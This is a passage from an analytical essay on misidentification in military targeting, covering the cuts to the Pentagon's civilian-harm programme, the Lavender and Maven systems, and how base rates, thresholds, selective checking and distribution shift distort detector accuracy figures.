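One objection is that strict identification rules put soldiers at risk. A soldier at a checkpoint who waits to be sure about an approaching car may die if it carries a bomb. Had Ahmadi been a bomber, a longer wait could have killed more people than the strike did. Pete Hegseth, who became defence secretary in January 2025, promised hundreds of generals and admirals an end to "politically correct and overbearing rules of engagement". The objection is partly right, because with the same evidence, a stricter standard lets more real attackers through.

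Lewis and Ilachinski's material suggests that much of the harm happened when waiting would have added little risk. Troops at checkpoints in Iraq tended to fire at perceived threats from much farther away than self-defence required. In Afghanistan, some air strikes that began in self-defence continued after the danger had passed. A little more evidence can also reduce both kinds of error. When a car kept coming after a warning flare, one soldier noticed the haze, judged that he had time for another flare, and fired it. The driver saw the second flare and stopped.

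A restriction meant to reduce harm can also increase it. Forces in Afghanistan stopped firing warning shots because a few had harmed civilians. Total harm then rose because troops had lost one of their few ways to warn drivers.

These examples are persuasive about situations with a few seconds or minutes to spare. They don't establish that strict rules never lead to a soldier's death. Showing that would require comparing troop casualties under stricter and looser rules in similar fighting. Lewis has called military worries about civilian-harm work unfounded, which is more than this evidence can support.

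### Whether AI would make it better or worse

People who put identification first disagree about AI. Some fear that it will repeat errors at a scale no human staff could reach. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that reviewers may not keep up with the longer lists of targets, or may give in to pressure to approve them without proper vetting. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, a commentary from the London defence think tank RUSI, warns that the technology may drive the decision when people and machines work at different speeds. It says the senior officers who accept the risk should know how accurate any automated assessment of harm to civilians is.

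Lewis and Ilachinski think militaries have neglected what AI could do for civilians. They propose several kinds of alert, each aimed at a mistake that people make repeatedly:

| What the software would flag | Why people miss it |
|---|---|
| A red cross, red crescent or other protective symbol | Operators concentrate on the threat, or use infrared, which makes colours hard to tell apart |
| A change at the site since staff estimated the likely harm | The estimate is a snapshot, and no standard process checks whether it has gone out of date |
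| People who enter the target area | Drone operators often zoom in just before they fire |
| A tracked vehicle that is no longer the same one | Nobody keeps asking whether it still matches the original intelligence |

They report that Australian forces have run field experiments on recognising protective symbols and found the function useful. Albergotti similarly argues that software might have noticed changes in satellite images that human analysts missed before the February 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran. Some legal scholars whom Marguiles cites go further and argue that the duty to take constant care of civilians includes trying to use such technology.

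Software that alerted the strike cell to the child two minutes before launch might have stopped the Kabul strike, but the cell would still have believed that Ahmadi was a bomber and could have attacked him later, somewhere with fewer people around. To correct the identification, somebody would have had to know that one of his stops was an aid organisation. Lewis and Ilachinski observe that the military treats visits to suspected enemy sites as evidence against a person but has no equivalent process for visits that suggest innocence. Software could help to build one, though somebody would first have to collect data on where aid groups, clinics and schools are.

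Both sides may be right, because they have different uses in mind. A false alarm can kill someone when software nominates targets, but it delays a strike when software looks for reasons to hold fire. If the software misses such a reason, the staff are no worse off than they would be without it. The second use is therefore much safer, provided that nobody treats the absence of an alert as clearance to fire. Jack Shanahan, who oversaw Project Maven at its founding, seems to hold a position between the two sides. He told Albergotti that militaries need the right balance between people and machines, and that reliance on machine outputs could cut short "critical human review".

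### The American programme and its reduction

For a few years the Pentagon employed staff to look for what the Kabul cell had missed. In 2022 it adopted the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan, which called for more thorough planning before an attack, including real-time maps of where civilians were (Allam, 2026, *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*). A Civilian Protection Center of Excellence followed in 2023 to train troops and collect data. According to ProPublica's *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed*, other staff inside the regional commands tried to understand life in combat zones, and some acted as a "red team" that argued against proposed strikes. The effort employed a little under 200 people and cost about $80 million a year.

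Officials told ProPublica that Hegseth considered the programme "woke" and at odds with "maximum lethality". In early 2025 he asked the top commanders to choose between cutting its staff by 65 per cent, keeping only a small office in Washington, and closing it. Nine chose the option that kept the most people, and two refused all three. Leaders at Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, wrote that cuts would bring "an increased risk of target misidentification" and make lethal operations less efficient.

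Hegseth's War Department cut its civilian protection staff, and by the time the Iran war began in February 2026, about two dozen people remained, some of them part-time. Central Command's team had shrunk from 16 to one. *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reports that the department's civilian protection centre went from 40 staff to nine during 2025, scrapped a database of harm records and began to develop an AI assistant to speed up its assessments. Officials told Turse that the remaining staff may not investigate major incidents such as Minab.

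The Pentagon has defended the changes. In February 2025 the acting Army secretary called the programme redundant. The department later said it was reviewing the structure and would move the functions directly into combat headquarters, according to the Czech site natoaktual.cz, which summarised a Politico report. Military Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* (2026) reports that Dan Driscoll, the Army secretary, told Congress in May 2026 that reorganisation had caused some of the disruption and that the Pentagon remained committed to reducing harm. A defence official also claimed that Maven offers a "better layer of protection", according to The New Republic's *Hegseth Swapped Key Pentagon Office for AI Before Iran War*.

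Moving these specialists closer to the people who choose targets would be a reasonable reform. But Central Command, where they would have had to go, lost 15 of its 16. The Pentagon could test the claim about Maven by publishing how many wrong nominations reviewers caught with the software and how many the old teams caught.

In May 2026 the DoD Inspector General (2026) reported on how well the Pentagon had carried out the plan. It found that meetings had stopped, staff had left and some funding had ended, although nobody had formally decided the programme's future, and that the department might no longer comply with a policy that federal law requires. By the end of 2025 the department had not fully met any of the plan's 11 main objectives, according to Al Jazeera. Some of these problems predate the cuts, and Just Security notes that many of the findings match what CIVIC had seen under the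 previous administration. Bryant, however, called the report a "whitewash" that played down the damage, The Intercept (2026) reported.

The Pentagon may now reverse part of the reduction. In April 2026 its policy chief, Elbridge Colby, proposed rebuilding the programme with 70 full-time staff and putting the centre under the Joint Staff. According to Turse, the centre still had nine people in July. Allam and Rose (2026) report in *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians* that the United States sent no delegation to a September meeting at NATO headquarters of a civilian-protection group it had co-founded.

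Human Rights Watch's *US Military Claims Legal Compliance Amid Unlawful Killings* (2026) argues that the cuts raise the risk of unlawful attacks. This is plausible, and Central Command predicted much the same, but the published numbers cannot confirm it. The Pentagon acknowledged 153 civilian deaths in 2025, a total that does not separate people misidentified as targets from bystanders. Such totals can also rise because a force strikes more often, and they depend on who counts as a civilian. CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026) notes that the total excludes everyone killed in American strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific. Human Rights Watch counts at least 221 dead since that campaign began.

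### What to measure instead

In Afghanistan, CNA used a better measure, the share of all strikes that harmed civilians. In January 2011 its analysts saw this rate worsen for several types of operation and alerted the headquarters. The headquarters changed its methods, and the rate came back down. A rising rate can reflect harder terrain or an enemy who hides among civilians, so Lewis and Ilachinski do not automatically treat it as proof of carelessness. The rate also combines misidentification with collateral damage and leaves out strikes on wrong targets that harmed nobody. To measure identification separately, a headquarters would need figures like these, for an imaginary month with 400 nominated targets and 300 strikes.

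| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Misidentification rate per nomination | 12 wrong identifications among 400 nominations | 3% |
| Correction rate before a strike | 9 of those 12 caught in time | 75% |
| Misidentification rate per strike | 3 wrong targets among 300 strikes | 1% |
| Recall on protected objects | 45 of 50 hospitals, schools and similar sites recognised | 90% |

Suppose one of the three strikes on wrong targets hit an empty building, another killed people whose deaths nobody reported, and the third killed civilians whose families complained. The harm rate would count only the third strike. The rate per nomination counts all 12 mistakes, including the nine that the staff caught, so evaluators can see a problem before anyone dies.

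Testers should report recall on protected objects separately because an average over all classes can hide a weak result on clinics. They should also break the results down by type of object and by conditions. Suppose software recognises 95 per cent of 900 protective symbols in daylight images and half of 100 in infrared. The combined figure is 90.5 per cent, but for a pilot looking through an infrared pod, the relevant figure is 50 per cent.

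On its own, a low correction rate could mean that the identifications were good or that nobody checked them. The headquarters would therefore have to report how many targets it reviewed, how it chose them, and whether the reviewers had any evidence beyond the original file. The samples also have to be fairly large. If 1 per cent of identifications are wrong, a random check of 100 will find no errors more than a third of the time. To be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below 1 per cent, reviewers would have to check about 300 identifications and find no errors.

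Measuring correct identification depends on records kept after the strike. In May 2026, the American commander in charge of the Iran war said his forces had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools. The Intercept reported that, on the same day, the inspector general noted that the military had stopped funding a database that could have served that purpose.

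## What an accuracy figure says about correct identification

A force that keeps no record of what its strikes hit has to judge its software by test scores, which can be badly misleading. A detector can be 95 per cent accurate while most of the vehicles it flags are harmless. Even a correct flag may not be enough to determine whether anyone is allowed to fire.

### One detector, two sets of vehicles

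Suppose a force watches 10,000 vehicles, 100 of which are rocket launchers. Its detector has a recall of 90 per cent, so it flags 90 of the launchers. Its false positive rate is 5 per cent, so it also flags 495 of the other 9,900 vehicles.

The detector correctly classified 90 launchers and 9,405 other vehicles, which makes it 95 per cent accurate. But only 90 of the 585 vehicles it flagged were launchers, a precision of 15 per cent.

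Now testers run the same detector on 5,000 launchers and 5,000 other vehicles. It flags 4,500 launchers and 250 others, so its precision is 95 per cent. It makes the same kinds of mistake at the same rates as before, and its precision has changed only because the mix of vehicles is different.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows why. Write $L$ for "the vehicle is a launcher" and $F$ for "the software flags it". The probability that both are true can be worked out from either end:

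$$P(L \mid F)\,P(F) = P(F \mid L)\,P(L)$$

Dividing by $P(F)$ gives the precision. Flags come either from launchers or from other vehicles, so $P(F)$ is the sum of those two parts. With $r$ for recall, $f$ for the false positive rate and $b$ for the base rate, the share of launchers among all the vehicles:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{rb}{rb + f(1-b)} = \frac{0.9 \times 0.01}{0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.05 \times 0.99} \approx 0.15$$

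The same rule is easier to use with odds. A flag multiplies the odds that a vehicle is a launcher by $r/f$, which is 18 here. In the field the odds start at 1 to 99 and rise to 18 to 99. On the balanced test set they start at 1 to 1 and rise to 18 to 1.

Testers have good reason to use balanced sets, because an estimate of recall from 5,000 launchers is much more reliable than one from 100. But precision measured on a balanced set does not carry over to places where launchers are rare. To reach 90 per cent precision in the field, this detector would need a false positive rate of about 0.1 per cent, a fiftieth of its present rate, with no loss of recall.

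Precision can also fall during a successful campaign. If the force destroys half the launchers and the other traffic stays the same, the detector flags 45 launchers and still flags 495 other vehicles, so its precision drops to 8 per cent. The force will not know the exact precision, since it doesn't know how many launchers remain, but it could calculate the precision for a low and a high estimate of that number.

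### Moving the threshold

Most detectors give each object a score and flag it if the score is above a threshold that somebody has chosen. The 90 per cent recall and 5 per cent false positive rate apply to one threshold. The other rows below are invented but follow the usual pattern.

| Threshold | Launchers flagged (of 100) | Others flagged (of 9,900) | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
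| Low | 98 | 1,980 | 5% | 80% |
| Original | 90 | 495 | 15% | 95% |
| High | 70 | 99 | 41% | 98.7% |
| Very high | 40 | 10 | 80% | 99.3% |

Accuracy and the number of missed launchers both increase with each row down the table. An engineer told to maximise accuracy would choose the very high threshold, which misses 60 of the 100 launchers.

Other measures also weigh false alarms against misses, each differently. Ish, Ettinger and Ferris (2021) trained a small classifier to demonstrate this in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Intelligence Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND. Accuracy, F1 and balanced accuracy, which gives the rare class more weight, each peaked at a different threshold.

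Assigning a weight to each kind of error would make that exchange rate explicit. The RAND researchers doubt that this works for intelligence, because the harms are measured in different units. A false missile warning disrupts a base's routine, while a missed attack kills people and destroys equipment. In targeting, both errors can kill people, so the harms are more alike, but weighing them is hardly easier, because someone must still decide how many wrongly struck lorries to accept for one more launcher. That decision should rest with a commander rather than with whoever sets the threshold.

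### How many flags reviewers can check

Low precision matters much less if people check every flag before anyone acts. Most of the 585 flags are wrong, but reviewers who check them all can find 90 launchers by looking at 6 per cent of the vehicles.

Ish and his co-authors built a model of this kind of triage. An analyst receives more items than she can read, and the software marks each as useful or not. She reads the marked items first, in random order, and turns to the others only if she has time left. While marked items remain, the number of useful items she finds is simply

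$$\text{found} = \text{precision} \times \text{items reviewed}$$

Once she runs out of marked items, she is left with those the software passed over, and each of these has only a small chance of being useful.

In their worked example, an imagery analyst receives 10,000 images a day, of which ten are useful, and has time to view 100. Without software, she finds one useful image every ten days. With a system that has 98 per cent accuracy and 62 per cent recall, she finds three a day. With one that has 99 per cent accuracy and 10 per cent recall, she finds only one a day. The second system is more accurate because it raises about 100 fewer false alarms, but it misses five more of the ten useful images.

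Applied to the launchers, the model gives these results:

| Vehicles reviewers can check | Low threshold | Original | High | Very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 launchers found | 8 | 21 | 40 |
| 169 | 8 | 26 | 70 | 41 |
| 585 | 28 | 90 | 71 | 43 |

Ish and colleagues show that, under fairly mild assumptions, the best threshold flags exactly as many items as the staff can review. Reviewers spend time on weak candidates while stronger ones wait if it flags more, and they finish early and have to search the rest almost blindly if it flags fewer. A supplier who doesn't know the size of the staff therefore can't say how well the product will perform, and a headquarters that loses reviewers should reset the threshold.

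The model is deliberately simple. The paper acknowledges that real analysts don't pick at random, that some items take longer than others, and that usefulness comes in degrees. The model also assumes that a reviewer recognises a launcher when she looks at one and rejects the lorries. In that setting, a false positive wastes a few minutes. If staff strike flagged vehicles without checking them properly, it becomes an attack on a lorry driver. A precision of 15 per cent is 15 times better than a random search, so it is excellent for choosing what to examine. It would be intolerable for choosing what to bomb, because 85 per cent of the flagged vehicles would not be launchers.

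### Type, identity, status and intent

If engineers perfected the detector, it would flag all 100 launchers and nothing else. But if both armies used the same model of launcher, and 20 of the 100 belonged to the force's own side, a fifth of its flags would point at friendly troops. The detector would still score 100 per cent on its test, because the annotators labelled launchers without recording which side they belonged to.

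This problem has nothing to do with base rates. The label that the testers scored was not the fact that mattered. At least four separate facts may bear on an attack, and each needs its own evidence:

| Question | For a vehicle | For a person | Evidence that could answer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type | Is it a launcher or a lorry? | Is it an adult or a child? | Sharp images, a view from another angle, a second sensor |
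| Identity | Which launcher is it, and whose? | Which man is this? | Unbroken tracking from a known place, markings, a friend-or-foe reply, a face or voice that other sources confirm |
| Status | May the force attack it? | Is he a fighter or a civilian? | What it carries or does, his role in an armed group, no-strike lists, legal review |
| Intent | Is it about to fire? | Is he planting a bomb or mending a road? | Behaviour over time, intercepted orders, the response to a warning |

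A detector trained on images mostly addresses the first row. It may help somewhat with the second if the vehicle has visible markings, but a truck's shape does not show who owns it or how the owner is using it.

Identifying individuals also has a base-rate problem. Wood and colleagues describe Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company that offered its services to Ukraine and claims to hold ten billion images, two billion of them from Russian social media. They say the reliability of its system is unclear. If software wrongly matched a given face to one stored image in a million, a search through ten billion images would return about 10,000 wrong matches, in addition to any correct ones.

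Status is harder to label because it depends on law and circumstances. A lorry may be a lawful target only while it carries shells, and hitting a burnt-out launcher again offers no military advantage. In *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (The Guardian, 2024), the Israeli military says a person is a lawful target if they are a member of an organised armed group or directly participate in hostilities. A tester would need evidence of membership or participation to label a person correctly.

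The laws of war also presume a person to be a civilian when that evidence is missing, as Human Rights Watch (2024) points out. It objects that software which rates a whole population for suspicion reverses this presumption. That criticism is strongest if a high score is enough to make someone a target. If the score is used only to choose which files an analyst opens, the presumption can still hold, provided the analyst has to find positive evidence and drops the case when there is none.

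Intent matters in fewer cases than the other three. A force may attack an enemy launcher even when it is parked and its crew is asleep. But whether a force may attack a civilian can depend on what he is doing, and a camera doesn't show the purpose of his movements. A helicopter crew in Afghanistan was right that children were digging in a road, but the digging didn't show whether they were planting a bomb, as the crew suspected.

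### Why mistakes stay hidden after use

Experience in the field often fails to expose a weak detector, because forces see the results of only some decisions. They have reasons to inspect places they bombed, such as deciding whether to bomb them again. Few people check a vehicle that the software flagged but the staff let drive away, and hardly anyone checks vehicles that it never flagged.

Suppose staff review the 585 flags in the earlier example, of which 90 are launchers, and attack the 100 that look most convincing. These turn out to be 60 launchers and 40 other vehicles. If the force checks only what it attacked, the software appears to be right 60 per cent of the time, though only about 15 per cent of its flags were launchers. The staff's judgement produced that improvement, but it is recorded as the software's accuracy.

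Suppose the force counts dead men as enemy fighters unless somebody proves otherwise. In 25 of the 40 wrong strikes, the victims were men and nobody investigated further, so officers record those strikes as correct. They leave out ten more because the wreckage is too badly burned to identify, so only five mistakes remain on the record.

| What the force counts | Recorded as right | Total counted | Measured precision |
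|---|---|---|---|
| Every flag, checked properly | 90 | 585 | 15% |
| Struck vehicles, checked properly | 60 | 100 | 60% |
| Struck vehicles, dead men presumed fighters | 85 | 100 | 85% |
| The same, without the unresolved cases | 85 | 90 | 94% |

The last figure nearly matches the 95 per cent from the balanced test set. A headquarters could easily mistake this for confirmation, but the match is a coincidence and both figures are far from the truth.

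Recall is distorted in a similar way. The detector missed ten launchers, and the force usually discovers a missed launcher only if it fires and somebody traces the rocket. If the force traces two of the ten, the other eight never enter its records. The records then show 60 launchers that the software flagged and two that it missed, which gives a recall of 97 per cent instead of 90.

Selective checking can also make the share of mistakes look much higher than it is, for example if investigators look only at strikes that drew complaints. A random sample that includes flags nobody acted on avoids both distortions. Checking 100 random flags would turn up about 15 launchers and reveal the problem.

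Missed launchers are much harder to sample. With ten among 9,415 unflagged vehicles, a random check of 1,000 would find one on average, and none about a third of the time. A force could plant its own vehicles that look like launchers and see how many the software flags, but this would test recall only on the vehicles it chose.

### Lavender and its reported 90 per cent

Probably the best-known accuracy figure of any recent war is the 90 per cent reported for Lavender, an Israeli program that scores people. It comes from +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation by Yuval Abraham that the magazine published with its sister site Local Call. Abraham interviewed six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war and had been directly involved in using AI to generate targets. Fortune (2024) reported that the magazine shared their accounts with The Guardian, and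 Ynetnews repeated the 90 per cent figure, citing The Guardian's description, so these articles are not three independent confirmations.

According to the officers, Lavender analysed surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and rated almost all of them from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants. It was trained on the records of known members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then searched for the same characteristics in everyone else. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, describes a similar machine. The book's examples of suspicious features include sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant and changing phones every few months.

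Human Rights Watch believes that Lavender, or a tool with the same underlying technology, uses "positive unlabelled" learning, in which software learns from some confirmed examples of what it should find and many people whom nobody has classified. The method is hard to test because an unclassified person with a high score may be a militant whom intelligence had missed or a civilian who resembles one, and the training data don't show which. Statisticians can estimate error rates for such methods if the confirmed examples are typical of the people they want to find, so Human Rights Watch is too sweeping when it calls the process largely guesswork. But Lavender's confirmed examples probably weren't typical. One officer, whom the article calls B., said Israel had not routinely tracked junior operatives before the war, and those were the people Lavender was supposed to find.

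No fixed score made someone a target. B. said that on days when targets ran out, officers lowered the threshold for attack because commanders kept demanding more targets. At its peak the system marked 37,000 people. B. added that the total changed constantly with the definition of a Hamas operative, and that broader definitions included police and civil defence workers.

Lowering the threshold adds only people whom the software rates as less likely to be militants. In an invented example, 10,000 people pass a high threshold and 90 per cent of them are militants. A lower threshold adds 27,000 more, of whom 60 per cent are militants. Overall precision falls to 68 per cent, and the number of people wrongly marked rises from 1,000 to 11,800. This is why an accuracy check at one threshold is a poor guide to accuracy at another.

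About two weeks into the war, the officers said, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected. They found it 90 per cent accurate at identifying affiliation with Hamas. The army had until then used Lavender only as an auxiliary tool, but it now let officers adopt the system's lists without examining the raw intelligence or asking why the software had chosen a person.

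Because the sample contained only people whom Lavender had marked, the 90 per cent is a precision. It could support some claims and not others:

| Claim | Could the reported check support it? |
|---|---|
| About 90% of the people marked at that time were affiliated with Hamas | Yes, if the checkers had sound evidence |
| 90% were lawful targets | Only if "affiliated" meant fighters |
| Lavender found 90% of Hamas's fighters | No, since nobody sampled the people it had not marked |
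| Lavender was right about 90% of Gaza's residents | No, for the same reason |
| 90% of people marked later, at lower thresholds, were affiliated | No, that would need a new sample |
| 90% of strikes hit the intended man | No, the check concerned who he was, not where |
| 90% of the people killed were militants | No, the check did not cover those around him |

The fourth claim would be a much worse result than the first. Suppose Gaza had 40,000 militants and Lavender was wrong about one resident in ten, militant or not. It would have marked 36,000 militants and 226,000 other people. The reported peak of 37,000 marks rules that out. If 90 per cent of those marks were correct, Lavender wrongly marked 3,700 people, or about 0.16 per cent of everyone else in Gaza. That is about a thirtieth of the launcher detector's false positive rate. A strict threshold could produce such a low rate, but it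 is a strong claim to base on one internal check.

The main weakness is that the article does not explain how the checkers decided that a mark was correct. If they used the same intelligence that had produced the rating, they may have confirmed little more than that the software had read that intelligence consistently. The sample size is a smaller weakness, since with 300 files the usual margin of error would give a range of about 87 to 93 per cent.

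They may also have used a loose definition. The article first describes the check as testing for affiliation with Hamas, but later says the remaining 10 per cent were not members of its military wing. Those are different tests, because Hamas also ran Gaza's government. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included employees of the Internal Security Ministry and civil defence workers, whom he did not consider militants. If 270 people in a sample of 300 were affiliated with Hamas, but 45 of them were policemen or rescue workers, the software would score 90 per cent for affiliation and 75 per cent for membership of the military wing.

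The officers said the software wrongly marked several groups whose communications resembled those of militants. It may have correctly identified police and civil defence workers as individuals but mistaken their status. It mistook the identity of people who shared a name and nickname with an operative or used a phone that had once belonged to one. Militants' relatives had connections to militants but did not share their role. One source said the lists included some minors.

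B. said most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a target had given his phone to a son, an older brother or a stranger, whom the army then bombed at home with his family. It is not clear whether the 90 per cent figure accounts for these cases. If it doesn't, and the right man still had the phone nine times in ten, then 81 per cent of marks led to the right man. Human Rights Watch argues that phone location data are not accurate enough to show that a particular person is in a particular place. The investigation also reports that the army sometimes hit a house when the target was not inside.

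Even a strike on the right man could kill many others. One officer gave the example of a militant at home with ten civilians. If every strike were like that, 100 strikes with 90 per cent correct identification would kill 90 militants and 1,010 other people. Real households and strikes varied, so this is not an estimate of the toll, but it shows how little can be learned about who died from a rate of correct identification.

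B. said he spent about 20 seconds reviewing each junior target, checking that the person was a man, usually by voice. The armed groups had no women in their military wings, so a woman on the list meant a mistake. This check could detect that a militant's wife was using the phone, but not that his brother was.

B. nevertheless defended the approach, saying he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. This is a serious argument, since angry and exhausted people make mistakes too. A fair test would compare Lavender with officers working through the same files, but nobody has published one. It would also have to account for scale. In earlier wars the army's list held a few dozen senior commanders. If officers had been wrong about one in five of 50 names, they would have wrongly marked ten people. At its reported error rate, Lavender would have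 wrongly marked 3,700 people at its peak.

The Israeli military rejects much of this account. It told The Guardian that it does not use AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. According to the statement, analysts must independently verify that each target meets the definitions in international law and in the military's own directives. The military also told +972 that officers examine each target individually.

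Part of the denial is hard to reconcile with what Israeli officers have said in public. In a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, the head of Unit 8200's AI centre described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants. He said his unit had used it in 2021 to identify commanders of Hamas missile squads, and that its staff ranked the results and set a threshold. He stressed that people make the final decision. The military may have meant that Lavender is a separate product, or that a ranking is not an identification, but it said neither in its statement to The Guardian.

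The military's statement about the review sets out what its directives require, while the officers describe what they did, so both accounts could be accurate if units ignored the rules under pressure. The officers also disagree about timing. One said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only for the first week or two, but others said Lavender's lists were approved after about two weeks and the system was used most widely some weeks later. It is therefore hard to tell how many strikes followed the 20-second procedure. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that the evidence suggests Israel used AI more for speed than for accuracy, which fits the pressure for targets that B. described.

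If the military's version is right, Lavender's 90 per cent is the accuracy figure for a search tool, and the error rate that matters is that of the analysts who checked its results. The military's statement does not include that rate.

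## Whether test scores hold in the field

In the launcher example, the detector's error rates were the same in the field as on the test set, and the different mix of vehicles alone cut its precision from 95 per cent to 15. In practice, the error rates usually change too. Suppose the force moves to a snowy region, where the detector's recall drops from 90 per cent to 60 and its false positive rate doubles to 10 per cent. Among the same 10,000 vehicles, it now flags 60 launchers and 990 other vehicles, so fewer than 6 per cent of its flags are correct.

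Test scores can fail to hold in the field because of what engineers call distribution shift, a difference between the data used to train or test a system and the data it receives in use. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a chapter of their study for the US Air Force, treats it as certain that deployed models will encounter conditions missing from their training data.

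### What changes between the test and the field

A detector relies on whatever pixel patterns separated launchers from other vehicles in its training images, and these may not be the features a person would use. From the side, a launcher has wheels, a cab and a tube, but from directly overhead both a launcher and a lorry look like long rectangles. Snow covers paint and blurs outlines, while dust and cloud reduce contrast. If nearly every training image shows a vehicle on sand, the model may partly depend on the contrast between vehicle and sand, which is absent in a forest.

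An enemy can deliberately make these problems worse. Camouflage mostly lowers recall, because it makes the detector miss launchers that are there. Decoys mostly raise the false positive rate, and a test set without decoys cannot show by how much. Annotators also have to decide how to score a flagged decoy, because the software has matched the shape correctly, but anyone about to fire a missile at it would consider the detection an error.

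Ihor Matviyuk, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times in 2026 that automatic targeting captures fewer than half of the targets at the front because they are camouflaged. This is a developer's estimate of recall with no published count, but he sells semi-autonomous drones and has little reason to understate their performance. He thinks automatic targeting works well in massive offensives, where targets are in the open. A detector could therefore do well in the first week of a war and badly a few months later, once enemy crews have learned to hide.

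New equipment causes a slower kind of shift. In *Sensing the Threat*, Shelby Pierson (2026), a former director for analysis at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), explains that an analyst often needs to know only whether an object is a tank or a truck, but targeting may require telling a T-72 tank from a T-90. Pierson adds that somebody has to keep updating these finer labels as the enemy modifies its vehicles and changes its camouflage, and that a model trained on a fixed set of images soon goes out of date.

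### Too few pictures of the enemy's weapons

Companies that build driverless cars deal with unfamiliar conditions by collecting more data, such as photographs of pedestrians and streetlights from every angle and in all weather. Militaries cannot do this with Chinese or Russian surface-to-air missiles. They may have many overhead images but very few from other angles, because those angles were not useful when the images were taken. Pierson reports that classification rules also routinely keep developers from the images they need to retrain a model.

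Developers increasingly use synthetic images, which they generate from real ones. The National Academies recommend this where real data are scarce or too hard to collect. It can work, but a synthetic image contains only what its makers thought to include. If they have never seen how a particular launcher looks under camouflage nets, they have to guess, and a detector trained on their guesses will do well on a test made of similar ones, even if those guesses are wrong. Testers should keep the real images for the test, even when they have hardly any.

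Test scores are less reliable when testers have very few real photographs of a weapon. If they have 20 of a launcher and the software recognises 18, the recall is 90 per cent, but the usual 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 70 to 97 per cent. The rarest weapons, which may be the ones a commander worries about most, will often have the least reliable scores.

### The Air Force test disclosed in 2021

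In 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior U.S. Air Force intelligence official, described a severe drop in accuracy in an experimental target recognition program. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reported his remarks. The algorithm performed well when it had to find a single surface-to-surface missile in data from a sensor that viewed it at a slant. Engineers then gave it data from a different sensor, in which it had to find several missiles seen from almost directly above, and it was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time".

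The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so it is impossible to tell from the result which change lowered the score. Simpson gave no sample size and did not explain whether the algorithm mostly missed missiles or mostly mistook other things for them. His test illustrates how far a score can fall, but it is too limited and too old to support many conclusions about current detectors.

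The algorithm's low score worried him less than its stated confidence of 90 per cent. He called it "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data.

Testers can put a number on that gap. They sort a system's detections into groups by confidence, then compare the average confidence in each group with the share that was right. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the size of the groups:

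$$ECE = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\left|\,\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m\right|$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of detections in group $m$, $N$ is the total, $\text{acc}_m$ is the share of the group that was correct, and $\text{conf}_m$ is the group's average confidence. Suppose a detector makes 100 detections. Sixty have an average confidence of 0.9, and 45 of those, or 75 per cent, are correct. The other 40 have an average confidence of 0.6, and 24 of those, or 60 per cent, are correct. The error is $0.6 \times 0.15 + 0.4 \times 0$, or 0.09.

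If Simpson's 90 per cent was an average, the calibration error in his test was at least $|0.25 - 0.90| = 0.65$. Sorting the detections into finer groups could raise that figure but not lower it, because gaps in opposite directions would no longer cancel out.

Staff who see 1,000 detections at 90 per cent confidence will expect about 100 mistakes. At the accuracy Simpson reported, they would get 750. If the software had given each detection a confidence of 25 per cent, it would have been just as inaccurate, but the staff would have known to check everything. Engineers can rescale confidence scores to match how often a system turns out to be right. But rescaling for a new angle or climate requires labelled images from those conditions, and a shortage of such images usually caused the problem in the first place.

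### Maven's 60 per cent

Maven's best-known recognition scores date from 2024, when Bloomberg reported that the system identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, against 84 per cent for human analysts. Military Times attributes the figures to Pentagon data and reports that Maven's rate fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. The education company DeepLearning.AI says in a summary, *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, that the scores came from tests and that the analysts worked with the 18th Airborne Corps, the unit that helped develop Maven Smart System. It also says that the training data emphasised deserts and that Maven did worse in other environments.

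Neither account names the people who ran the tests, gives the number of images, or specifies whether the software and the analysts were tested on the same ones. Both describe the task only as identifying objects. "Correct 60 per cent of the time" could mean that Maven missed four objects in ten (60 per cent recall) or that four in ten of its labels were wrong (60 per cent precision).

Comparing 60 per cent with 84 per cent also leaves out the images that nobody had time to view. If both figures are recall, and the analysts can view only a tenth of the imagery, they will find 8.4 per cent of the objects in the full set, while the software will find 60 per cent.

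These scores are out of date, but people still quote them as current. Military Times wrote in 2026 that Maven "can" identify objects at roughly 60 per cent, although the models have changed since Bloomberg's report. CSIS says that, by all accounts, the platform's performance has improved dramatically since the Army exercises of 2023 and 2024, but gives no recognition score. On its page *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, the NGA claims that Maven can tell objects from non-objects with "high accuracy", but gives no figure that anyone can check. No later score seems to be public. The newer Maven figures count targets per day, users and staff, and none of them measures how often a label is right.

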